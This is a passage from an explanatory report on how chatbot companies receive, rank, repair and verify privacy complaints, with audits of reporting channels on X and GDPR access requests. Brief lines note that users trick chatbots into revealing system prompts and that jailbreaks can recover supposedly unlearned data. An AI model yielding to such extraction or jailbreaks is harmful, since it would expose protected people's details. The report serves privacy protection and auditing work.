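OpenAI asks for links to the chats that contain the information. Only the tenant can create a link to his chat, and anyone who obtains the link can read the address, so the link is another way for the address to leak. Anthropic accepts screenshots or a description of the answer. Screenshots are easier to supply than links but also easier to fake.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a standard AI Flaw Report for researchers who find faults in AI systems. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list its main fields. Some of them would suit the landlord, while others require knowledge she doesn't have:

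| Field in the flaw report | Use in a form for the public |
|---|---|
| System | A list of product names; staff can work out the version |
| Time | An approximate date is enough |
| Description of the flaw | Yes, in her own words |
| How to reproduce it | Optional, since she may not know the tenant's exact question |
| Policies violated | Leave this to staff |
| How often the flaw appears | Leave this to staff |
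| Tags that help set priorities | Replace with a plain question about danger |

The form should also ask what she wants the company to do and how it can contact her safely. In the proposed form, software fills in some fields and others are optional, which would help here too. If the tenant reports from inside the chat, the software can attach the time and model version without asking him.

Longpre and Appel argue that an email address alone is not enough, because it doesn't let people report anonymously and still stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. The landlord can't be fully anonymous, since the company has to know whose address to block, but she could use a case number and a private message page instead of her everyday email.

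They also propose a centre that would pass each report to every company affected. If one website supplies her address to five chatbots, she could complain once instead of five times. But the centre would also send her address to more companies, so it should ask her first.

### Reproducing the answer

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a person's address once and a refusal the next time. If the address appears in 2% of answers, a reviewer who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. A company that closes every case it can't reproduce in ten tries will wrongly dismiss most complaints about a fault this rare.

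The company could instead look up the tenant's original conversation, but staff should ask him first because they would be reading his private chat. Otherwise they need to reproduce his conditions as closely as they can, including the model, the language and whether web search was on. They should use a test account with no stored memories, so that an address saved from an earlier chat doesn't distort the result. The tests also write her address into the company's logs, so staff should delete those copies once the case is over.

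Comparing answers with and without web search can help locate the fault. Suppose staff get the address in 30 of 100 answers with search on and in 2 of 100 with search off. The chatbot is probably finding the address on a website in most of those 30 answers, but the model also seems to have learned it in training. Removing the website from the search results would fix only part of the problem.

### Ranking urgency

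If staff handle reports in order of legal deadline, they may not open the landlord's report until the fourth week. It is better to order reports by how much danger they involve. The form can ask whether the information could put someone at risk of violence, but some people will tick that box just to get a faster answer.

The box can help even if people overuse it. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a week, of which 50 come from people in danger. If all 50 tick the box and so do 20% of the others, 240 reports go into the urgent queue. Only about one in five of those is urgent, but reviewers can reach all 50 by reading less than a quarter of the week's reports.

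The company can also block the address on the first day and investigate afterwards. If the report turns out to be false, the chatbot will have withheld an address for a few days. A temporary block on a news story about a politician would be harder to justify.

### What the legal deadlines cover

| Law | What it covers | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data, including data in a private answer | Tell the person what it has done, or why it refuses | One month, extendable by two |
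| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images that someone publishes on a platform without consent, including AI-made ones | Remove the image and known identical copies | 48 hours after a valid request |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content that a service stores for its users | Confirm receipt, decide and explain the decision | No fixed number of days |

Only the GDPR helps the landlord while her address stays in a private chat. The company must tell her within one month what it has done. Where she has a right to erasure, it must also erase the data "without undue delay", which in an urgent case should mean much sooner than a month. The company may extend the one-month deadline by up to two months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell her and explain why within the first month.

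An identity check can delay the start of the one-month response period, because Anthropic counts from the day it receives a "verifiable" request. If the landlord writes on 1 March and supplies acceptable proof on 15 March, Anthropic's answer is due by 15 April, or by 15 June with the full extension, and a former partner could find her long before then.

The 48-hour rule took effect for platforms on 19 May 2026. It covers images, so it can't help with an address. It also applies mainly to services that publish what users post. If a classmate makes an intimate image in a private chatbot and never shares it, the rule probably doesn't apply.

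Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, heavy fines and immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to take down whatever people report. She fears that people will use the law against consensual sexual content and political speech.

The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, a procedure known as notice and action. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address, but a private answer has no public location. A more basic difficulty, Binns and Edwards explain, is that the law's hosting rules concern content "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. But the company's model wrote the answer to the tenant's question.

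If the tenant publishes the answer on X or shares it through a public link, the case for applying these rules is much stronger, because a service now stores the text at his request. The landlord can then ask the service to remove the post or link, though the chatbot could still repeat the address.

Outside Europe she may have no comparable right. Saltman notes that roughly half of American states have no comprehensive privacy law.

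### Deciding what should happen

OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. Among other things, it considers whether the person has a public role, how sensitive and current the information is, whether it comes from an official register, and how its appearance affects the person's safety. No single factor is decisive. The landlord is a private individual in danger, which favours removal, but she may run her letting business from home, which would weigh against it.

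This kind of balancing can handle unusual cases, but it is slow, and two reviewers may reach different decisions. A company could instead remove every private home address on request. This rule would sometimes hide the address of a business, but staff could decide the landlord's case in minutes.

The false fraud accusation would require a different kind of decision. OpenAI does not independently investigate disputed facts, so the landlord would have to supply reliable evidence that she has no conviction. A court document would help, but people who never had a court case may struggle to prove that they have no conviction. She would not need such evidence for the address, because she is objecting to the disclosure of her correct address.

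Reviewers also need written rules because reports can reflect prejudice. Microsoft gives the example of people who flag pictures of same-sex couples as offensive. The number of complaints about an output is therefore a poor guide to whether the company should remove it.

### Blocking the answer

The quickest repair is a filter that stops any answer containing the landlord's name. Binns and Edwards describe the case of Alexander Hanff, who discovered in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers described him as dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and it responded with what he believed was a filter on his name. Hanff thought this was inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it does not appear to have done.

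A name filter blocks too much. If 200 people share the landlord's name, the filter also stops the chatbot from discussing the other 199, who never complained. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor. A name filter can also miss questions that identify someone without using their name, such as where "the woman who owns the flats on Elm Road" lives.

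Blocking the address itself doesn't affect other people with her name, but the company has to store the address and recognise it in different spellings. The filter could also reveal the address. If the former partner asks the chatbot to repeat several addresses and it refuses only one, he can guess that it is hers.

The company can avoid that clue by instructing the chatbot to refuse all requests for private people's addresses. Binns and Edwards also consider putting a list of protected names in the system prompt. They expect such instructions to be imperfect. Users also sometimes trick chatbots into revealing their system prompts, which would expose everyone on the list.

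### Removing the web page from search

If the address comes from a website, the company can stop its chatbot from using that page. This doesn't affect answers about other people with the same name, but another site may have copied the address, or the same site may publish it again on a different page. Blocking the whole site would catch more copies but also remove its useful pages.

The landlord still has to contact the website, and OpenAI warns that removal from ChatGPT doesn't affect search engines. Removing the page also doesn't change the model's weights, and 2 of 100 answers contained the address even with search off. Binns and Edwards note that a chatbot answering from search results may still use information it learned in training.

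### Finding and changing what the model learned

Engineers have to know what a model has learned about the landlord before they can remove it. Staufer's WikiMem dataset, made for this purpose, contains more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation, spouse or blood type. An engineer could adapt Staufer's test to see whether the landlord's real address ranks above 100 false ones.

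The result depends heavily on how strict the test is. Staufer phrased each fact in 11 ways. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a memorisation rate of about 39% for well-known people and 22% for lesser-known people on a strict measure that required consistent success across phrasings. When a fact counted if any phrasing worked, the rate for well-known people rose to more than 80%. The landlord needs the looser measure because her former partner can try as many phrasings as he likes.

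Staufer tested facts such as birthplace and citizenship, not addresses. The test also shows what a model associates with a person, which may differ from what a chatbot will write, since the chatbot may refuse to answer. And the landlord has to give the company her correct address before anyone can run the test.

Once engineers know what to remove, the surest method is to retrain the model without the documents that contain it. That is a very expensive way to remove one address, and it works only if the engineers find every copy. Binns and Edwards describe a cheaper variant: engineers train the model in segments and save the weights along the way, so they can go back to the affected segment without starting again.

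Machine unlearning is meant to reduce the influence of particular documents without full retraining, but it can also damage the model's other abilities. In one set of tests that Binns and Edwards discuss, performance fell heavily over the first 0.8 million forgotten documents, then not much further up to 3.3 million. They infer that hundreds of thousands of requests could seriously degrade a model, although handling them in batches does less damage than handling them one at a time. Google receives hundreds of thousands of search removal requests a year.

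Unlearning the landlord's information might take relatively little work, because few documents mention her. But unlearning may not be permanent. Staufer cites research in which people recovered supposedly unlearned information through further training or jailbreaks.

Engineers can also edit a fact by changing the weights in certain layers of the model. Binns and Edwards report that such edits can survive rephrasing, so a model edited to give a new location for the Eiffel Tower will also give that location when someone asks about a famous iron lattice tower. This suits the GDPR's right to correction and could help with the false fraud conviction, but it would be a dangerous way to hide an address. If engineers replaced the landlord's address with another real one, they could send her former partner to a stranger's home.

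A new model may learn the address again from the same web pages. Binns and Edwards suggest comparing training data with a list of earlier removal requests. To keep the landlord's details out, the company would then have to store them for as long as it trains models.

They also suggest the remedy should be proportionate to the harm. American regulators have ordered companies to delete models in some consumer cases, but deleting a general-purpose model over one address would take it away from every user. A working filter may be enough for the landlord, even though it leaves the weights unchanged.

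### Deleting stored chats

The address may also remain in the tenant's chat history, where the chatbot can retrieve it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of information that remained after attempts to delete it. ChatGPT repeated a fact that a user had asked it to forget. Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, removed a fact from its saved memories but later retrieved it from the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted the prompts that mentioned Paris, but the chatbot's remaining answers still showed where the user lived.

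Ohrimenko's proposed system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model used to write each answer. If a tenant deletes a message containing their landlord's address, DeLLM uses these records to delete the answers that drew on it, then any answers that drew on those. To keep one deletion from erasing most of the history, DeLLM gives the model only a few relevant messages at a time.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. After deletion requests, an ordinary system with memory still correctly answered 96% of questions about the deleted facts, while DeLLM correctly answered 2.5%. DeLLM still answered every question about the facts it was meant to keep. In a smaller test on 20 of these people, deleting all messages with similar wording could match DeLLM's deletion rate, but the model could then answer only about 26% of questions about the other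 facts.

DeLLM can miss connections between a user's messages. If the tenant deletes the address but has also written that his landlord lives above the bakery, the second message may remain. The landlord can't delete anything from the tenant's account. The company could search everyone's chats for her address, but that would intrude on far more people than the original answer did. It could more reasonably disable any shared link, remove the address from copies its staff made, and ask the tenant to delete his chat.

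### Confirming the repair

Staff can test a database by running every query that might return the address. Binns and Edwards point out that this is impossible with a language model, because people can phrase a question in endless ways and the answers vary. The company therefore has to ask many times and estimate how likely it is that the fault remains.

If the address still appears in a share *p* of answers, the chance of seeing no sign of it in *n* independent tries is

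(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the fault appears in 2% of tries, the chance that 50 tries all look clean is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Staff who stop there could easily tell the landlord that the fault is fixed when it is still present. They need about 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Share of answers with the fault | Chance that 50 tries miss it | Tries needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
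| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

These attempts take little work when the report is about an address, because software can submit the questions and search the answers for the street name. Checking for a false accusation takes more work, because the output can imply in many ways that someone is a criminal.

The tries should also cover different phrasings. Suppose one of ten phrasings produces the address 20% of the time and the other nine never do, for an average of 2%. If staff try each phrasing 15 times, they have only a 3.5% chance of missing the fault. If they instead pick one phrasing at random and use it for all 150 tries, they have at least a 90% chance of missing it.

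The address can also still appear in answers after a clean test. If it appears in 1% of them, a former partner who asks 30 times has a 26% chance of getting it. The company should therefore test its refusals with persistent and hostile questions as well as the tenant's original one. It has to repeat the tests when it releases a new model or changes its search system.

### Replying and appealing

Microsoft advises designers to consider how to tell people that their feedback has arrived and what will happen to it. The landlord should get an acknowledgement with a case number immediately, and a second message once staff have blocked the address. A template reply, like the one Holmen received, would leave the landlord unsure whether it is safe to stay at home.

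The final reply should explain which repair the company made and what problems remain. "We have removed your data" would be misleading if the company had only added a filter. The company could write that the chatbot did not give her address in any of 149 tests, that the model itself is unchanged, and that a named website still publishes the address. This reply takes more staff time, but it tells her where she still has to complain. The company shouldn't describe exactly how the filter works, since that would help someone get around it. If the address reappears, she should be able to reopen the case without sending her ID again.

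If the company refuses, the GDPR requires it to tell her why within a month and that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention the regulator in their instructions. Complaining to a regulator is free but can be slow, as Holmen's case shows. The company can offer a faster appeal to a different employee, ideally one with the authority to order a different repair. This takes another review, and the second employee may repeat the first one's mistake if the file contains no new information. The landlord should therefore be able to add evidence, such as a protection order against her former partner, and the temporary block should stay in place until the appeal ends.

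## How well reporting channels work and how to test them

A company can answer the landlord within a month, tell her the problem is fixed, and still leave her address in its chatbot's answers. Outsiders can test a reporting channel by reporting outputs they know are violations and watching what the company does. The clearest such test involved images on the social network X, not a chatbot.

### Fifty fake nudes on X

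*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking X to take down a nude image. One is to report it under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. The other is to send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that requires platforms to act promptly when a copyright owner reports an unauthorized copy.

The researchers generated five images of fictional women and used facial recognition and reverse image search to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new accounts. They then reported the 25 posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity and the 25 from the other five as copyright infringement.

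X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, after 20.3 hours on average. In the nudity group, it removed none in three weeks and did not respond to the reports. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group. It took no action against the five in the nudity group, even though its nudity policy says it will immediately and permanently suspend anyone who posts such images.

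Both groups contained the same five images with the same hashtags. The accounts were all created within three days, had no profile photo and followed popular accounts about neutral topics such as cooking and pets. The researchers used a web form for both kinds of report and reported each post separately so that different reviewers might handle the reports.

The copyright and nudity reports still differed in some ways. The copyright reports were longer, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short one in a pretest, and they went out a week later. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap between 100% and 0%. A more serious problem is that X required official ID for nudity reports but not for copyright reports, and a fictional woman has no genuine ID. X could therefore have had a legitimate reason to reject the nudity reports, although it never asked for more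 information about them, as it had for the short copyright report.

With 25 removals out of 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true removal rate runs from 86% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate *x* at which 25 removals in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*x*²⁵ = 0.025, so *x* ≈ 0.86.

By the same reasoning, 0 removals out of 25 give an interval from 0% to 14%. Both intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if X decided each report independently, but X removed all the copyright group's copies of any one woman's image within minutes of each other. If each group contained only five independent decisions, one for each woman's batch of copies, the intervals would widen to 48–100% and 0–52%. Chance would still be a poor explanation. If X had removed five of the ten batches at random, the probability of removing exactly the five copyright batches would be 1 in 252.

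The researchers could not ask X's moderators for consent without ruining the test. Their university's review board classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects, which they see as a sign that such boards give too little ethical guidance. They chose X partly to spare Reddit's volunteer moderators from having to look at the images. The posts averaged about eight views each in three weeks. Another concern is that the researchers used the copyright notices to make legal claims on behalf of women who don't exist. The researchers argue that their 25 notices added very little to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year.

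The audit covered only X, and its images showed only young white women. X might also respond differently to an image that thousands of people have seen.

### Legal pressure

Under American law, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks liability, but Section 230 largely protects it from liability for other content its users post. The audit's result is consistent with platforms prioritizing reports by legal risk. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li says that platforms respond to legal pressure but don't act out of goodwill.

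The two kinds of report also give reviewers different tasks. X allows consensual adult content, so a reviewer who receives a nudity report has to judge whether the woman agreed to the post. A copyright notice comes with a signed legal statement and a link to the original. This could explain why X would be slower with nudity reports or reject some of them, but it doesn't explain why X left all 25 unanswered for three weeks.

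Copyright law is a poor substitute for a working privacy channel. The person who took a photo usually owns the copyright, so a woman photographed by a former partner may have no claim, and a deepfake victim may not have one either. X also passes the details in a copyright complaint, including the sender's name and street address, to the person who posted the image.

The audit appeared in conference proceedings in October 2026, but its data are from 2024 and do not show how X handles nudity reports today. On 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal requirement. Hindi reports a possible penalty of $53,088 per violation, so ignoring 25 valid reports could now cost a platform about $1.3 million. Published tests of removals since enforcement began are hard to find. Repeating the audit would be a good way to find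 out whether the new law has worked.

### Forms that are hard to use

Researchers have looked more closely at platforms' reporting forms than at what happens after someone submits one. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the end of that period, it had found some way to report intimate deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. It could not find a link that worked without logging in for five of the 16, though two of those said they would offer one from 19 May. Some reporting options were easy to overlook. Bluesky's was under "Adult content", and TikTok had an online form, but Indicator could not find a dedicated option in its app.

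*Mapping the Burden*, a 2026 Harvard white paper by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, examined the reporting steps on seven platforms between February and May. All seven let people report without an account, but not always on the same terms as account holders. Google encouraged people to sign in for faster help, and Reddit didn't accept screenshots as evidence. Snapchat asked people to report the same image twice, once in the app and once on the web. None gave a clear timeline for a decision or a way to ask questions afterwards.

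TikTok and X hide a reported post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else during the review. A woman who reports an image and then checks from her own account could therefore think the platform has removed it. Anyone testing a channel has to check from a different account.

Harlan and colleagues note that they could not experience the forms as someone in distress would. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images of themselves. They describe the reporting processes as hostile, opaque and ineffective. According to Harlan and colleagues, one interviewee had repeatedly blocked her abuser on Reddit, which then prevented her from reporting him. An expert trying a form for the first time would be unlikely to find that fault.

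Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. More than half of those who reported intimate image abuse to a platform received no response, and 41% had reported content more than three times to try to get one. Interviews with people who seek help from a charity or volunteer for research can't give a reliable failure rate for all reports, because people whose first report worked have less reason to take part.

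### Requests for a copy of one's data

*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) examined how Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp respond to GDPR requests from people to see their own data. Two long-time users requested their data in 2023, and the researchers compared the responses with ones from 2018. None of the seven services met every requirement.

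Microsoft performed worst. The two users had trouble finding the form, and authentication codes sent by email never arrived. Only one received any data, a single file on app and service use that lacked even basic account information. In contrast, one response from Amazon contained 15,906 files in 212 folders with no main page to explain them. Even a response that arrives on time can therefore be of little use to the person who asked for it.

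Pöhn and Gruschka compared responses over time and concluded that Amazon and Apple had left data out of their earlier ones. Amazon's 2023 response, for example, included 44 new files with old content, such as a viewing history going back to 2014. Users could not have detected the omissions from a single request in 2018, because people usually ask for a copy to find out what data a company has.

The study had only two users, so it can't show how often requests fail. But it gives some reason to doubt that a legal duty is enough, since the GDPR already required these companies to respond properly. A company is probably more likely to comply when the complainant can easily detect a failure. A copyright owner can see whether an image is still online, but someone who requests their data can't see what the company has left out. Failures are also hard to detect for people who complain about a chatbot.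 The landlord would have to ask it about herself many times, in many ways, to find out whether a repair had worked.

### What chatbot companies publish

These tests concern platforms and ordinary online accounts. The findings about reporting forms apply fairly well to chatbots, because a login requirement or a confusing menu obstructs someone reporting a chatbot's answer just as it obstructs someone reporting a photo. The removal rates don't apply, because deleting a post is simpler than stopping a model from repeating an answer.

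Published independent tests of how chatbot companies handle privacy complaints are also hard to find. The test of ChatGPT's parental alerts examined a different channel, and the evidence on privacy complaints is mostly individual cases, such as the template reply Holmen received.

Some companies publish their own counts of user data requests. OpenAI received 1,633,986 data access requests worldwide in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It completed all but 534 at least in part, and took less than 72 hours on average. It also received 751,976 deletion requests and completed 739,248, or 98.3%. xAI reports 229,589 downloads of account data in 2025, with an average response time of one day and no refusals.

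We can learn very little from these large numbers about how companies handle complaints like the landlord's. xAI's figure counts users who downloaded their own data through the product's settings, which software can handle without human judgment. OpenAI's totals also include requests that users make through its own tools. If 1,000 of the deletion requests had come from people objecting to a chatbot's answer about them, and OpenAI had refused them all, they would have been only 0.13% of the total. OpenAI would need to publish separate figures for complaints about answers, including how many it accepted and whether the answers changed.

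There could be many such complaints if people knew where to send them. Staufer reports that private individuals make 84% of the requests to remove pages from Google's search results, which is about 39,000 a month.

Chatbot users can also have trouble with privacy controls. *Position* (2025) describes how Gemini users had to find the relevant setting among dozens of Google services. It calls such systems "deliberately complex", but a confusing menu doesn't prove that the company intended the confusion.

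Published figures can be wrong or incomplete even when the law requires them. California requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to report how many consumer requests they receive. Stanford researcher Daniel Ho found their disclosures "far from complete" (Stanford University, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds large differences between social media companies' own reports and the records in an EU database, both in the number of moderation actions and in how many are described as automated.

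### Eight measures and how they mislead

Judging whether a reporting channel works takes more than one measure. These eight cover the process from when a person looks for the reporting form through the period after the problem is fixed.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Findability | People who find the right form without help, as a share of those who look | Testers who know the company's website do better than the public |
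| Completion | Submitted reports as a share of those people started | People who give up before the first page don't count |
| Time to first action | Time until the company first does something that reduces the harm | An automatic acknowledgement may count as action, and unresolved cases may be left out |
| Correct decisions | Reports decided correctly, as a share of all decided reports | Accepting everything scores well if most reports are justified |
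| Repair rate | Justified reports after which the output stops, as a share of all justified reports | The company may test only the question in the report |
| Recurrence | Repaired outputs that return, as a share of all repaired outputs | A short follow-up misses later returns |
| Wrongful removal | Legitimate outputs that the company blocks, as a share of those people report | People may never notice that an answer is missing |
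| Complainant burden | Time, steps, documents and repeated exposure to the harmful output | The average leaves out those who gave up |

A small number of reports is especially easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 people have a good reason to complain about a chatbot's answers, 40% of them find the form, and half of those submit it. The company receives 200 reports. It then puts the form behind a login. Now only 10% find it, half of those still submit it, and the company receives 50 reports. The harm hasn't changed, but the company can announce that complaints have fallen by 75%. Its response time will probably improve too, because its staff have fewer cases to handle.

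The company can also make the channel look better by choosing what to divide by. Suppose it accepts 160 of the original 200 reports and repairs 120 of those outputs, but 12 of the problems later return. It could truthfully say that it repaired 75% of the cases it accepted, even though only 108 of the 1,000 people who had reason to complain, or about 11%, got a lasting repair.

An average response time can mislead when it covers only resolved reports. In the X audit, X removed half of the 50 reported images in an average of 20.3 hours, but that average leaves out the other half, which were still online three weeks later. It is better to report the share of cases resolved within a day, a week and a month, and to count unresolved cases as failures at each point.

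To measure how often reviewers decide reports correctly, testers need to know the right answers in advance. Harlan and colleagues report that Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and took action on 49.7%. That could mean about half of the reports were unfounded, or that Reddit rejected tens of thousands of justified ones.

Wrongful removal is just as hard to estimate. According to Harlan and colleagues, users appealed 894,000 of Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta restored 750,000 items, or 84%. These restorations show that Meta made many mistakes, but the 84% rate can't be applied to all its removals because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. A company without an appeals process would have no restorations to report. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on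 platforms to publish figures on removals under the Take It Down Act, which does not require them to do so.

A measure of the complainant's burden has to count every report a person makes about the same harm. In their pretests, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that reporting one copy of an image did not lead X to remove a second copy, even one posted by the same account. Someone reporting 50 copies at ten minutes each would spend more than eight hours and would have to look at the image repeatedly. The Take It Down Act's rule on identical copies should reduce this work, but people still have to search for copies on other websites.

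### Estimating the harm nobody reports

A company can't count the people who never complain, but it can estimate their number by comparing two sources. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose users report 200 cases in which a chatbot gave out someone's private address. An independent audit of the same chatbot over the same period finds 150 cases, and 30 of these are also among the users' reports. Users therefore reported 30 of the audit's 150 cases, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all cases, the 200 reports are 20% of the total:

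total = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000.

The two sources together found 320 different cases, so about 680 appeared in neither. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. With 30 matches among 150 cases, the true share that users report could be between about 14% and 27%, so the total could be between roughly 740 and 1,390.

The estimate also assumes that both sources cover the same kind of harm over the same period, and that every case they count is real. The auditors have to recognise when a report and an audit finding concern the same case. A user's report must not change the chance that the audit finds that case, and the cases users are more likely to report must not also be the ones the audit is more likely to find.

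The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose there are 2,000 cases, 400 of them conspicuous and 1,600 subtle. Users report 160 of the conspicuous cases and 40 of the subtle ones, while the audit finds 120 conspicuous cases and 30 subtle ones. The totals are again 200 and 150, but about 49 cases now appear in both sources, because both mostly find the conspicuous ones. The formula therefore estimates a total of about 610, which implies that users report a third of all cases, when they actually report a tenth. When both sources tend to find the same kinds of cases, the formula overestimates the share that users report.

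Other failures raise the estimate. If the company had repaired 15 of the 30 matching cases before the audit reached them, the audit would find 135 cases with 15 matches, and the estimate would rise to 1,800. If instead the auditors failed to recognise 10 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,500. False reports also inflate the estimate. If 50 of the 200 reports were false and none of those matched an audit finding, the correct estimate would be 750.

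Some harms are invisible to both sources, such as when a chatbot guesses someone's sexuality from posts that another user pasted in. The formula can't estimate how many such cases there are.

Matching the two lists creates another privacy problem, because the auditors and the company would have to exchange the names of people whose addresses have already leaked. The auditors can instead ask the people in their sample whether they reported the problem. They can then estimate what share of cases people report, and they need no data from the company to do so. To estimate the number of cases, they would still need the company's total number of reports.

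### A test for a chatbot company

An outside group could adapt the X audit to private home addresses. It would recruit volunteers in the EU, where the GDPR applies, and, with their consent, ask the chatbot for their addresses. If the chatbot revealed addresses as often as Grok did in Futurism's test, the group would need about 330 volunteers to find 100 whose addresses it revealed. Other chatbots may refuse more often, which would require recruiting more volunteers or testing a different kind of personal information.

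The group would then assign these 100 people at random to the first three rows of this table. The last row requires 20 more volunteers, such as local councillors.

| Volunteers | What they do | What the group learns |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ask for removal and cite the GDPR | Whether the channel works |
| 40 | Ask for removal in plain words | Whether citing the law makes a difference |
| 20 | Wait 30 days before reporting | Whether answers change without a report |
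| 20 | Ask the company to hide accurate information about their public duties | How often the company removes too much |

The GDPR protects the first 80 people equally, whether or not they mention it. If the company repaired 80% of the cases that cited the law and only 50% of the others, its staff would be responding to legal language rather than to the harm. A test with 40 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% would require almost 300 people in each group.

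Unlike fictional people, consenting volunteers have the advantage that they can pass an identity check honestly. The group shouldn't forge documents, but it can still use fictional people to try out its methods. For example, it could publish a web page about an invented person who "lives" at the group's own office. If the chatbot picks up that address, the group can check, without exposing anyone, that its software recognises different spellings of it.

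Each volunteer would first get ten minutes to find the right form, starting from a search engine. The group would record how many succeed and then give everyone the link, because otherwise the people who had the most trouble would drop out of the rest of the test. Volunteers would also note how long the form took to complete and which documents the company requested. They should write in their own words and send their reports on different days over two months, so that the company is less likely to handle them in a batch, as X did.

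Software would ask for each address 20 times a day from fresh accounts with no stored memories. If an address appeared in 30% of answers before the report, the chance of 20 answers in a row omitting it without a fix would be less than 0.1%, so the group could identify the day the company acted. An address that rarely appeared would need more questions. Once the company says it has fixed a case, the group would ask at least 149 more times in varied phrasings, and repeat this after 30 and 90 days and whenever the company releases a new model.

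The councillors would openly ask the company to hide accurate information about their votes and expenses, so their requests would be truthful. The company should refuse, and the group would check that the chatbot still answers questions about these subjects. If the company agreed to hide the information, the councillors would ask it to restore it when the test ended.

Anyone in danger from a former partner should report immediately and stay out of the experiment, because even a 30-day wait could be harmful. The group should also get an independent ethics review, since the company's staff would be taking part without knowing it. At half an hour each, the 120 requests would take staff about 60 hours, which could delay other people's complaints. But most of the requests would be genuine, and the group could give the company its results afterwards.

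The same volunteers could help estimate how much harm goes unreported. When they join, the group would ask the 100 people whose addresses appeared whether they had already complained to the company. If three had, the estimated reporting rate for such cases would be about 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the company disclosed 600 justified complaints of this kind from the same countries, the estimated total would be 20,000 cases, with a range of about 7,000 to 97,000. People who volunteer for a privacy test are probably more likely than others to have complained, so the true total may be higher than the estimate.
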